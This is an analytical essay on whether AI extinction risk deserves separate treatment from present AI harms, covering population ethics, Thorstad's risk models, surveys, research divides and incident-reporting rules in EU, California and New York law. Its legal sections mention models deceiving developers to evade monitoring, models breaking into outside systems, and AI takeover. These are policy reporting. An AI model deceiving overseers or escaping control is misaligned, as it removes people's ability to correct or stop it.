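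They could still agree to make a longer delay possible. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing down automated AI research. This is almost a textbook case of option value. Judge Richard Posner, whom Sunstein quotes, similarly described modest early cuts in carbon emissions as buying an option to stop global warming more cheaply later. Building ways to verify a slowdown would cost far less than a slowdown itself and would commit nobody to one. But as Jasjeet Sekhon, one of the signatories, wrote in a comment on the statement, people need to build these tools before they need them.

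Keeping options open isn't always best, though. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A company that can cancel its own delay may be tempted to do so when a competitor releases something better. If so, a binding rule for the whole industry would protect it from a choice it expects to regret. But the rule would be harder to drop if it turned out to be a mistake.

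## How much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors

How long to wait before launching a superintelligence depends partly on whether future generations count. So does Parfit's comparison of a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second war causes only about 1% more deaths, so if it is far worse, the reason must be the future it prevents.

### People who would never exist

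On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends such a view, on which extinction makes things neither better nor worse, all else being equal. This is a restricted form of the intuition that creating happy people is neutral. For Roberts, what matters is doing the best possible for everyone who does or will exist.

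If an AI killed everyone, everything else would not be equal. On Roberts's view, this would be wrong in the way any other mass killing is, but the 99% war would be almost as bad. The 99% war might even be worse if the survivors' descendants had lives so miserable that they were not worth living, because their suffering would count against it, and the total war would leave nobody to suffer.

Roberts is replying to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. McMahan relies on a case from Jonathan Glover, in which a pill gives everyone alive the best possible life but makes them all infertile. Everyone who takes the pill benefits, so if it would be bad for everyone to take it, the reason can't be its effect on them. McMahan argues that the reason must be that people who could have had good lives will never exist.

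Roberts accepts much of McMahan's argument, including that possible people matter for their own sake and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it. But she distinguishes ordinary losses, such as a pedestrian's injuries in a car accident, from what she calls existential losses, which people suffer by never existing. McMahan's conclusion follows only if existential losses count too, and Roberts thinks he hasn't established that. She also finds the conclusion troubling in practice because, if extinction is the very worst outcome, preventing it could justify making many existing people much worse off.

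Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to create a child whose whole life would be misery. McMahan argues from parity that if that child's suffering is a reason not to create it, a happy child's happiness ought to be a reason to create it. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists in the outcome that is bad for it, while the happy child doesn't exist in the outcome where it misses out on happiness. This is consistent, but it causes a problem when we judge the whole future, because any long future will contain some miserable lives. If those count against it and happy lives never count in its favour, a painless extinction starts to look like an improvement. Mogensen has argued that this asymmetry between misery and happiness doesn't lead to that conclusion, but its defenders do need some way for happy lives to make up for miserable ones.

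Possible people might also have claims of their own. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, borrow from Parfit's later work the idea that coming into existence can be good for someone even if it isn't better for them than never existing. One objection is that nobody could satisfy the claims of everyone who might exist. Beard and Kaczmarek think many objections to such claims wrongly assume that they would have to be equivalent to the claims of existing people.

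Even if a future person's claim counted for a thousandth of a living person's, Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives would together have as much weight as $10^{13}$ living people, over a thousand times the current population. This holds only if small claims can be added together, which Scanlon rejects.

Someone who rejects all of these replies still has an excellent reason to prevent an AI from killing eight billion people. But unless they agree with Frick that humanity is valuable in itself, they lack a reason to spend much more on preventing a danger that might kill everyone than on preventing an equally likely one that might kill nearly everyone.

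### A century at a time

Even if future people count fully, it still matters how many of them there are likely to be. Someone who dies in a crash a week before a fatal illness would have killed them has lost only a week of life. Mogensen mentions a similar puzzle about extinction: if humanity had narrowly escaped a disaster, the same cause might have wiped it out soon afterwards.

The philosopher David Thorstad develops a model of this problem in *High risk, low reward*, building on earlier work by Ord. Let $v$ be the value of a century of human life, and let $r$ be the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. Humanity gets through one century with probability $1-r$, two with probability $(1-r)^2$, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

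$$v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \cdots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If $r$ is 10%, the future is worth nine centuries. If people remove all of this century's risk and none of the later risk, they are certain to get this century and can expect another nine after it, a gain of one century. More generally, removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk is worth $fv$, whether the risk is high or low. Removing all of it raises the value of the future from four centuries to five if $r$ is 20%, and from 999 to 1,000 if $r$ is 0.1%.

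A century of human life is still worth a great deal, so removing a tenth of the risk would be worth something like 800 million lives at today's population. But Bostrom valued a cut of one millionth of one percentage point at a hundred million lives. In the model, with $r$ at 10% and his assumption of a billion people alive at a time, the same cut is worth a hundred lives. Parfit's two differences also become about the same size, because extinction would prevent only nine billion future lives in expectation, and the 99% war would kill nearly eight billion people.

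Bostrom's much larger figure assumes that once humanity escapes the present danger, it lasts for its full billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long requires an extinction risk of only one or two in a million per century.

Removing one danger also achieves less when others remain. In the same paper, Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme to cut biological risk by 1%. In one of their models, the programme cost $31 to $1,600 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rose to between $12,500 and $625,000, because humanity would probably soon die of something else. By the same reasoning, solving alignment would gain humanity less time if an engineered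 plague was likely to follow.

More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing extinction risk less than one might hope. In one case, Thorstad assumes that the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 centuries like this one. If value did not grow but people could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, including this one, they would gain only five-ninths of a century's value.

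### Does the danger pass?

The result changes if this century is unusually dangerous. Suppose the risk is $r$ now and falls to a lower level $s$ in every later century. Removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk is then worth

$$fv \times \frac{r}{s}$$

With extinction risk at 10% this century ($r$) and 0.1% in each later century ($s$), humanity can expect about a thousand centuries if it survives this one. Eliminating this century's risk removes a 10% chance of losing them, which is worth 100 centuries. The argument that extinction is vastly worse than other catastrophes therefore depends on the future being much safer than the present. High risk now makes prevention more valuable only if the risk later falls.

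The risk also has to fall soon. The figures in the table are for the value of removing all of this century's risk, when the risk is 10% a century for as long as the danger lasts.

| How long the danger lasts | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 7 | 66 | 656 |
| 20 centuries | 2 | 14 | 136 |
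| 50 centuries | 1 | 1.6 | 7 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should take great care. The second has almost no chance and might as well enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a safer future. One is that people might become wiser and more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's population came to care about everyone, it would have only twenty times as much at stake, and the argument needs a much larger change. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids could also aim one at the Earth. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could easily defeat a few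 colonists on Mars.

He leaves AI out of this discussion, although it may be the best reason to expect the danger to pass. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, much of the risk comes from the first system that could take over. People who got past that point with an AI they could trust might use it to stop plagues and hostile AIs, and the risk could fall steeply within decades. But if many companies could keep building new superintelligences, one success wouldn't be enough. An AI powerful enough to stop them all would also be close to the one in *AGI and Lock-in* that enforces a constitution forever, so the safest future might be one that nobody could change.

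Critics have also objected to Thorstad's confidence. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the point that a low value for preventing extinction requires the chance of ever bringing the risk close to zero to be close to zero itself. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a full billion years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 10% a century forever, and a 10% chance that it falls after this century to one in a million. Removing this century's risk is then worth

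$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100{,}000 \approx 10{,}000\ \text{centuries}$$

This reply is strong against anyone who is sure that the risk will stay high. But nearly all of the value comes from the one-in-ten chance. Someone who put that chance at one in a million would calculate a value of about 1.1 centuries, and no experiment could determine which number to use.

The model also assumes that $v$ is positive. Mogensen notes that Parfit, in his last years, wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. He also cites philosophers who think animals would be better off without us, because people make so many of them suffer and will probably continue to. If the suffering in an average century outweighs the good, a longer future is worse than a shorter one, so extinction would prevent a loss.

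### Small chances and enormous stakes

Many people are uneasy about letting an unlikely outcome decide so much. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell calls the general principle fanaticism: any bad outcome is less bad than some tiny chance of an extreme disaster. With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, a plan with one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction saves 10,000 lives in expectation, and many plans have odds that good. A health ministry that went by expected lives saved would close a hospital certain to save 9,000 people and use the money to fund one of these plans.

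Fanaticism is harder to avoid than it seems. Imagine you are guaranteed one extra year of happy life, then offered a series of swaps. Each swap cuts your chance of winning to 99% of what it was and makes the prize a million times longer. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 2,000 of them your chance of winning anything is about one in 500 million. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. On a "reckless" theory, you should give up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous. On a "timid" theory, you may turn down any gain, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

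This puzzle matters much less if AI has a several per cent chance of causing extinction. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that 10% is a normal probability, of the sort people reason about constantly. A landlord who learned that a roof had a 5% chance of collapsing this winter would repair it. Counting only people alive today, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and lowering the chance to 4% would save 80 million lives in expectation.

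*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that we should look at the probability that an action makes a difference, rather than the size of the risk. A 10% risk of extinction would be no reason to fund someone with one chance in a trillion of preventing it. But suppose that 10,000 researchers could together lower the risk by one percentage point. Each would have, on average, one chance in a million of making the difference. If they all ignored a chance that small, nobody would do the work and everyone would face the extra percentage point of risk. A government that could pay for all of them would have one chance in a hundred of making the difference, which is not tiny.

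Published estimates of extinction risk vary widely and measure different things. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate was 6% for extinction from any cause this century. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19%. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI within a century at one in ten. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people who work on AI safety give informal estimates such as 10%, 20% or 50% for extinction within a decade, and sometimes 99%. Yudkowsky has said the chance is above 95%.

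Most of these people chose to study extinction, and someone who thought the danger negligible would be less likely to make a career of it. Nobody can check their estimates against past human extinctions, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to base policy on such numbers. The two surveys also predate the break-ins of 2026. Still, if a sceptic put the risk from AI at 0.1%, that would mean eight million expected deaths. At one in a billion, the expected number would be eight, and extinction could be a priority only if we also counted vast numbers of future people.

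The more likely AI extinction is, the less the case for prioritizing it depends on Parfit's judgement. Someone who agrees with Roberts about the unborn but puts the risk at 10% has more reason to work on it than someone who agrees with Bostrom but puts it at one in a billion and distrusts tiny probabilities.

### What the public thinks

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him, and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that they did. The study included 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and the University of Oxford's students. Its main experiments described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the three outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then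 said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The study counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Some participants read a version in which the victims were zebras, and others read one in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth read that survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

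| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly about the victims and tend to forget the future. The zebra results and the British sterility results support this, though the American increase for sterility was not statistically significant. The sterility version is the closest to Glover's pill, because nobody dies. Even so, most participants in both countries did not find extinction uniquely bad, which fits Roberts's view fairly well. In a separate study, Americans were asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, and their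 average answer was close to neutral.

The reminder changed people's answers, but an experiment can't show how much weight a consideration deserves. Schubert and colleagues think the answers to the basic version may not be people's considered views, and they found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder mentioned only one side. If it had asked people to think about the victims, the share who found extinction uniquely bad might have fallen.

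Between 2022 and 2024, Coleman and colleagues ran five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, which they published in February 2026. They asked about extinction from any cause, not only AI. The median American participant put the chance at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%, though the two groups' answers did not differ significantly overall. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, participants gave median answers of 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

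Those thresholds are remarkably high. With eight billion people alive, a 30% chance of extinction means 2.4 billion expected deaths, and it is hard to think of anything a government could put ahead of preventing them. But participants may not have meant the numbers seriously. When Coleman and colleagues asked some Americans about a risk to a city of a million people before asking about extinction, the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, yet those participants gave extinction no more priority over health care or education than the others did. A short course in expected value didn't change their priorities either, although it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

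The answers also depend on the question, and the following two results can't both reflect a settled opinion about what matters most. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. In another, participants ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

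Surveys like these can't establish whether an unborn person has a claim to exist, just as a poll in 1700 could not have shown that slavery was acceptable. But they can correct mistakes about what people believe, and they are useful to a government that wants its citizens' support. In the first of Coleman and colleagues' studies, the median American guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and thought it should spend 11%. Voters with that view can support spending more on prevention without agreeing with Parfit.

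## Whether research and law in fact treat the two as separate

One practical argument for separation is that the methods and institutions for other AI harms would leave the risk of extinction too high. Researchers and legislators have been dividing up this work for several years, so their choices can be compared with the line that supporters of separation would draw. These choices are only weak evidence of where the line should go, because academic fields can split over old quarrels and legislators often copy each other.

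### How it looked in 2020

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out 29 directions for technical research that might help to prevent AI from causing human extinction. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk at length. They related the subject to existing work on safety and ethics in three points:

- The AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence.
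- Solving their safety problems could still help. A self-driving car endangers individual lives, and a solution that also worked for much more capable systems would make extinction less likely. A solution that worked only for cars could give people a false sense of security.
- Problems of fairness, accountability and transparency mostly don't threaten anyone's physical safety, but they could become matters of survival if AI gained much more influence over the world. Badly governed human institutions can endanger the public in the same way.

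The first point describes the systems of 2020 and is now dated. The second has held up better, and it applies to polite chatbots as much as to self-driving cars. Critch and Krueger thought the overlap with present-day problems was "a feature, not a bug", because it gave researchers with different concerns something to work on together. They also expected people to pursue many of their 29 research directions for reasons unrelated to extinction.

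They focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because it is more concrete and because nearly everyone agrees that it matters, not because it is irreversible. They thought many of the principles for preventing extinction would also apply to smaller catastrophes.

### What 3,555 papers are about

The collaboration they hoped for has mostly not happened. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers come from the field's two main conferences, which both began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety set adds work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection. Both sets end in July 2025.

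They measured which words were distinctive of each field. One of them also read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories from a list of risks and remedies. The table gives some of the results.

| | Almost only in AI ethics | In both | Almost only in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Injustice, racial disparity, no way to challenge an automated decision | Systems that nobody can explain, poor benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use | Catastrophic risks, tampering with an AI's reward signal, AI that improves itself |
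| Remedies | Involving affected people in design, fairness across overlapping groups | Audits, learning human values, protecting privacy, provoking a system to misbehave in tests | Most work on a model's internal mechanisms, monitoring its written reasoning |

Even on the topics in the middle column, researchers in the two fields often have different goals. Ethics researchers want explanations that people can use, so that someone who is denied a loan can find out why and perhaps change the outcome. Safety researchers mostly want to see inside the model so they can monitor and control it. A method that works for a safety team might not help the loan applicant.

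The study shows two research communities, but the division between them does not separate work on extinction from work on other harms. Much of the safety literature is about systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions or that an attacker can fool. Those failures matter for a delivery robot as well as for a superintelligence, and most would do limited harm. Someone who wanted a field devoted to unrecoverable outcomes would have to separate it from the rest of AI safety.

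Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used an AI model to score the papers from 1 to 4 on how directly they engage with the other field and how far they combine the concerns of both. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not find. Of the rest, 95.4% scored low on both measures, and they call these papers "disengaged". Another 72 combine the two sets of concerns without discussing the other field much, 59 do both, and 32 attack the other field or reject its framing. About 26 of those 32 are ethics papers. The hostility that Aaronson described is therefore rare in published research, though it may well be more common on social media, which the study did not cover.

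The figure of 95.4% is easy to over-read. The two researchers describe disengagement in their general discussion as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score shows only that a paper was about something else. Most papers on heart disease don't discuss cancer, because it isn't their subject. The scores are also rough. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their scores agreed only modestly with the model's (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the second check is less independent than the first.

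The fields overlap most often on values. Of the 59 papers that do both, about 31% deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values an AI should follow, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 deals with making systems robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

When the two fields work on safeguards separately, a safeguard from one may create a problem that the other is trying to solve. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. So the two fields have good reason to test their safeguards together, even if each keeps its own methods.

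### Experts put every risk on one scale

A government with one budget has to compare the risks whether or not researchers do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to help with this, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

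The study divided AI risk into 24 categories, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated severity only for categories they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how bad they expected the next five years to be. For example, an expert who put 20 points on catastrophic, 30 on severe, 30 on substantial and 20 on minor would give a mean severity of

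$$0.2 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 2 = 3.5$$

They did this twice. One scenario assumed that governments and companies carried on as they were, and the other that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five categories came out as the most severe in the first scenario:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
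| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Social harms rank alongside the dangers that safety researchers usually stress, and the gap between first and fifth place is only 0.05 points. In the second scenario, the chance of catastrophe was about 12% each for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm; about 11% each for inequality and unemployment and for centralised power; and 9% for AI that pursues its own goals. The figure for environmental harm should be treated with particular caution, because only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in it.

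This ranking can't support the conclusion that present injustice is as grave as extinction risk. On the study's scale, physical harm is catastrophic if it involves "more than 1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity". A million people are one in 8,000 of those alive. A 20% chance of killing two million people would therefore add as much to the score as a 20% chance of killing everyone, although the expected deaths are 400,000 in the first case and 1.6 billion in the second. A financial loss of over $100 billion would also count as catastrophic, even if nobody died.

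So the experts compared extinction with other harms on a scale that doesn't capture the difference between them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with lock-in, which they suggest might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap between those estimates and the 21.5% in the table arises because specialists in a danger tend to give higher estimates than forecasters with good track records. But the threshold clearly matters too, and the 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

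The results on responsibility are more useful for the question of institutions. For nearly all of the 24 risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to the companies that develop general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. Saeri and colleagues reason that one model can enable cyberattacks, spread false information and speed up weapons development, so a safeguard on the model can reduce several risks at once. This is a fair argument for a common regulator, but it doesn't show what the regulator should do about each risk, because the study didn't cover which remedies would work.

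### What the laws single out

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of harm in one statute. It has rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, where the main concern is people's rights, though most of those rules do not apply yet. It also has duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which includes risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, describes one way to fulfil these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

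The chapter names irreversibility as one of six features that contribute to a systemic risk, along with others such as speed and the potential to set off chain reactions. A risk has this feature if it may be "difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers lasting changes that would take extraordinary effort, money or time to put right, as well as changes that nobody could ever undo. This is close to Sunstein's idea that reversibility is a matter of cost, and it would cover many kinds of lock-in. But a risk can be systemic without being irreversible, because the essential features are that it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the European market, and can spread at scale.

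Developers must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that this list leaves out fundamental rights. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, using examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy and concentrated power, but they have more discretion over what they find. So the EU protects rights and guards against catastrophe in the same statute, but this chapter's requirements are stricter for catastrophe.

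The chapter defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is closer to the argument for separation than any death toll could be, because it describes losing the power to correct a mistake. The EU lists loss of control under its own heading, but developers put it through the same steps as manipulation. They identify the risk, analyse it, and decide whether it is acceptable before they put the model on the market.

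American states mostly address catastrophic AI risks and other AI harms in separate laws. The law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts New York's RAISE Act, which focuses on catastrophic risk, with most other state AI laws, which focus on matters such as bias and discrimination. California passed its own catastrophic-risk law, SB 53, before New York did, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

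The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
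- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An earlier draft put the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A harm at either threshold would be large but bounded, since investigators could study it and courts could award compensation. Extinction would exceed the later threshold by a factor of about 160 million, but the definition has no further category for harm on that scale and doesn't mention extinction or reversibility.

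The words "single incident" also exclude the slow harms that critics in AI ethics describe. A model that killed 60 people in one night would count, but not one that contributed to 6,000 deaths one at a time by keeping people from medical care.

Someone worried about extinction could still defend a low threshold. An AI that evaded control and injured 51 people might be an early version of one that could do much worse, and regulators should hear about it while they can still act. On this reading, the list of three behaviours matters more than the numbers, because it identifies ways a disaster could grow. California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A model that can escape control may be dangerous before anyone sells it, whereas a biased lending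 model needs no such rule while it is still in the laboratory.

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it now shares some key definitions with California's law but differs markedly in other provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that the state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules. An existing financial regulator will thus supervise catastrophic AI risk, whereas supporters of separation usually have a dedicated institution in mind.

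| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Act in force, in stages; code voluntary | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Covers rights as well as catastrophe | Yes | No, other laws do | No, other laws do |
| Treatment of irreversibility | One contributing feature among six | Not in the definition of catastrophic risk | Some key definitions follow California's |
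| Separate category for extinction | No | No | None in the definitions it shares with California |

Lawmakers treat catastrophic harm from advanced models differently from everyday harm, but they don't treat extinction differently from a catastrophe with survivors. This is a weaker separation than the argument for a separate problem requires. The reason may simply be enforcement, since a court can count injuries and dollars, but nobody would be left to bring a case after extinction.

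### Would incident reports serve both?

Incident reporting is a good remedy to test, because both the European code and California's law include it. Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer has to send a first report soon after learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, but can send the full analysis of causes later. The deadline for the first report is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights law.

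These deadlines don't follow severity or irreversibility, since a death is worse than most cyberattacks and just as irreversible as a ruined power grid. They are better explained by how much a warning could still achieve. A report can't help someone who has died, but a prompt report of a breach may stop it spreading to other systems.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death resulting from stolen or altered model weights or a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts even if no one is hurt, as long as it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not come from a test designed to provoke it.

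The table applies both sets of rules to five cases, each assumed to involve a model advanced enough for the rules to cover. Some resemble cases from earlier sections, but the software that led to Williams's arrest and the hospital algorithm were specialised systems, so probably neither set of rules would have covered them.

| What happens | European code | California |
|---|---|---|
| A model's mistake leads to a wrongful arrest | Report within 15 days if it breaches fundamental rights law | No report |
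| A chatbot contributes to a user's suicide | Report within 10 days | No report, unless the developer had lost control of the model |
| A model gives some patients less help than equally sick people | Report within 15 days, if anyone notices the harm | No report |
| A model under test breaks into outside systems, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | Probably no report |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and no harm follows | No report for this alone | Report within 15 days if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

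The European rules cover more of the present harms than California's law does. They also deal better with the break-ins of 2026, which are among the most useful warnings so far about losing control of AI. California's law is specifically about catastrophe, but it can miss precursors to one when nobody is hurt. It would probably not have required a report on the break-ins, because they injured no one and, in the four cases that Anthropic assessed, the models didn't try to conceal anything.

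California handles deception better than the European chapter does. The chapter defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Developers must include data on near misses when they report a related incident, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own. This is a reasonable way to limit paperwork for harms people can recover from, since they can learn plenty from the harms that do happen. But it is a poor rule for extinction, because near misses and smaller failures are all that anyone could report.

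One office could collect reports of both harm that has already happened and possible loss of control, but it would need two triggers. For a wrongful arrest or a suicide, the harm itself should trigger the report. For a system that might escape control, the trigger has to be behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The second trigger is also less reliable, because a developer deceived by its model would have nothing to report.

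The two kinds of report also need different readers. Williams could sue Detroit because he knew what had happened to him. A patient whom an algorithm has passed over may never find out, and a confidential report to a regulator would not change that. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law and will publish only anonymous, aggregated information, starting in 2027. Secrecy is sensible if a report explains how a model got past its safeguards, because others could copy the method. It is much harder to justify when someone needs the facts to claim compensation.

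Outside audits could fill some of the gaps, since an auditor can look for problems that nobody has reported, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital algorithm. Safety and ethics researchers both already work on auditing, but among the few papers that connect the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers took up public oversight, including audits and incident reports, compared with 1 of the 21 ethics papers.

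The California draft with the 100-person threshold would have required audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the new profession of AI auditors time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. This leaves the decision about whether an incident is serious enough to report mainly to the developer.

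## Whether attention to extinction risk draws attention from present harms

A state can pass laws on both catastrophic AI and biased hiring software, but its legislators have limited time for hearings. Critics of extinction warnings often say that attention to extinction risk comes at the expense of present harms. Joy Buolamwini wrote in October 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which Price criticises at length.

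Critics repeated the complaint in September 2026, after several technology executives called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. In Jacobin, Seymour (2026) argued in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling investors how important their work is.

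Timnit Gebru makes a slightly different argument. In a Democracy Now! interview, she said that AI executives market their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how unreliable they are, and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. If she is right, extinction talk could do harm even if the public worried about bias as much as ever, because the same worry would lead to weaker rules than it otherwise would. So evidence about public concern can't test her claim.

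### A fixed pool or a growing one

Häggström sets out two ways that attention might work. If the total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, any attention AI safety gains comes from AI ethics. But warnings about extinction might also convince people that AI in general matters, so that the total grows and some of the new attention goes to AI ethics.

Let $A$ be the attention that extinction risk receives and $B$ the attention that present harms receive. Suppose that each extra unit of $A$ makes the whole pool grow by $k$ units. Then

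$$\Delta B = (k - 1)\,\Delta A$$

If the total attention paid to extinction risk and present harms is fixed, present harms lose as much attention as extinction risk gains. If the total grows, present harms still lose some attention when it grows by less than extinction risk gains, and both subjects gain when it grows by more.

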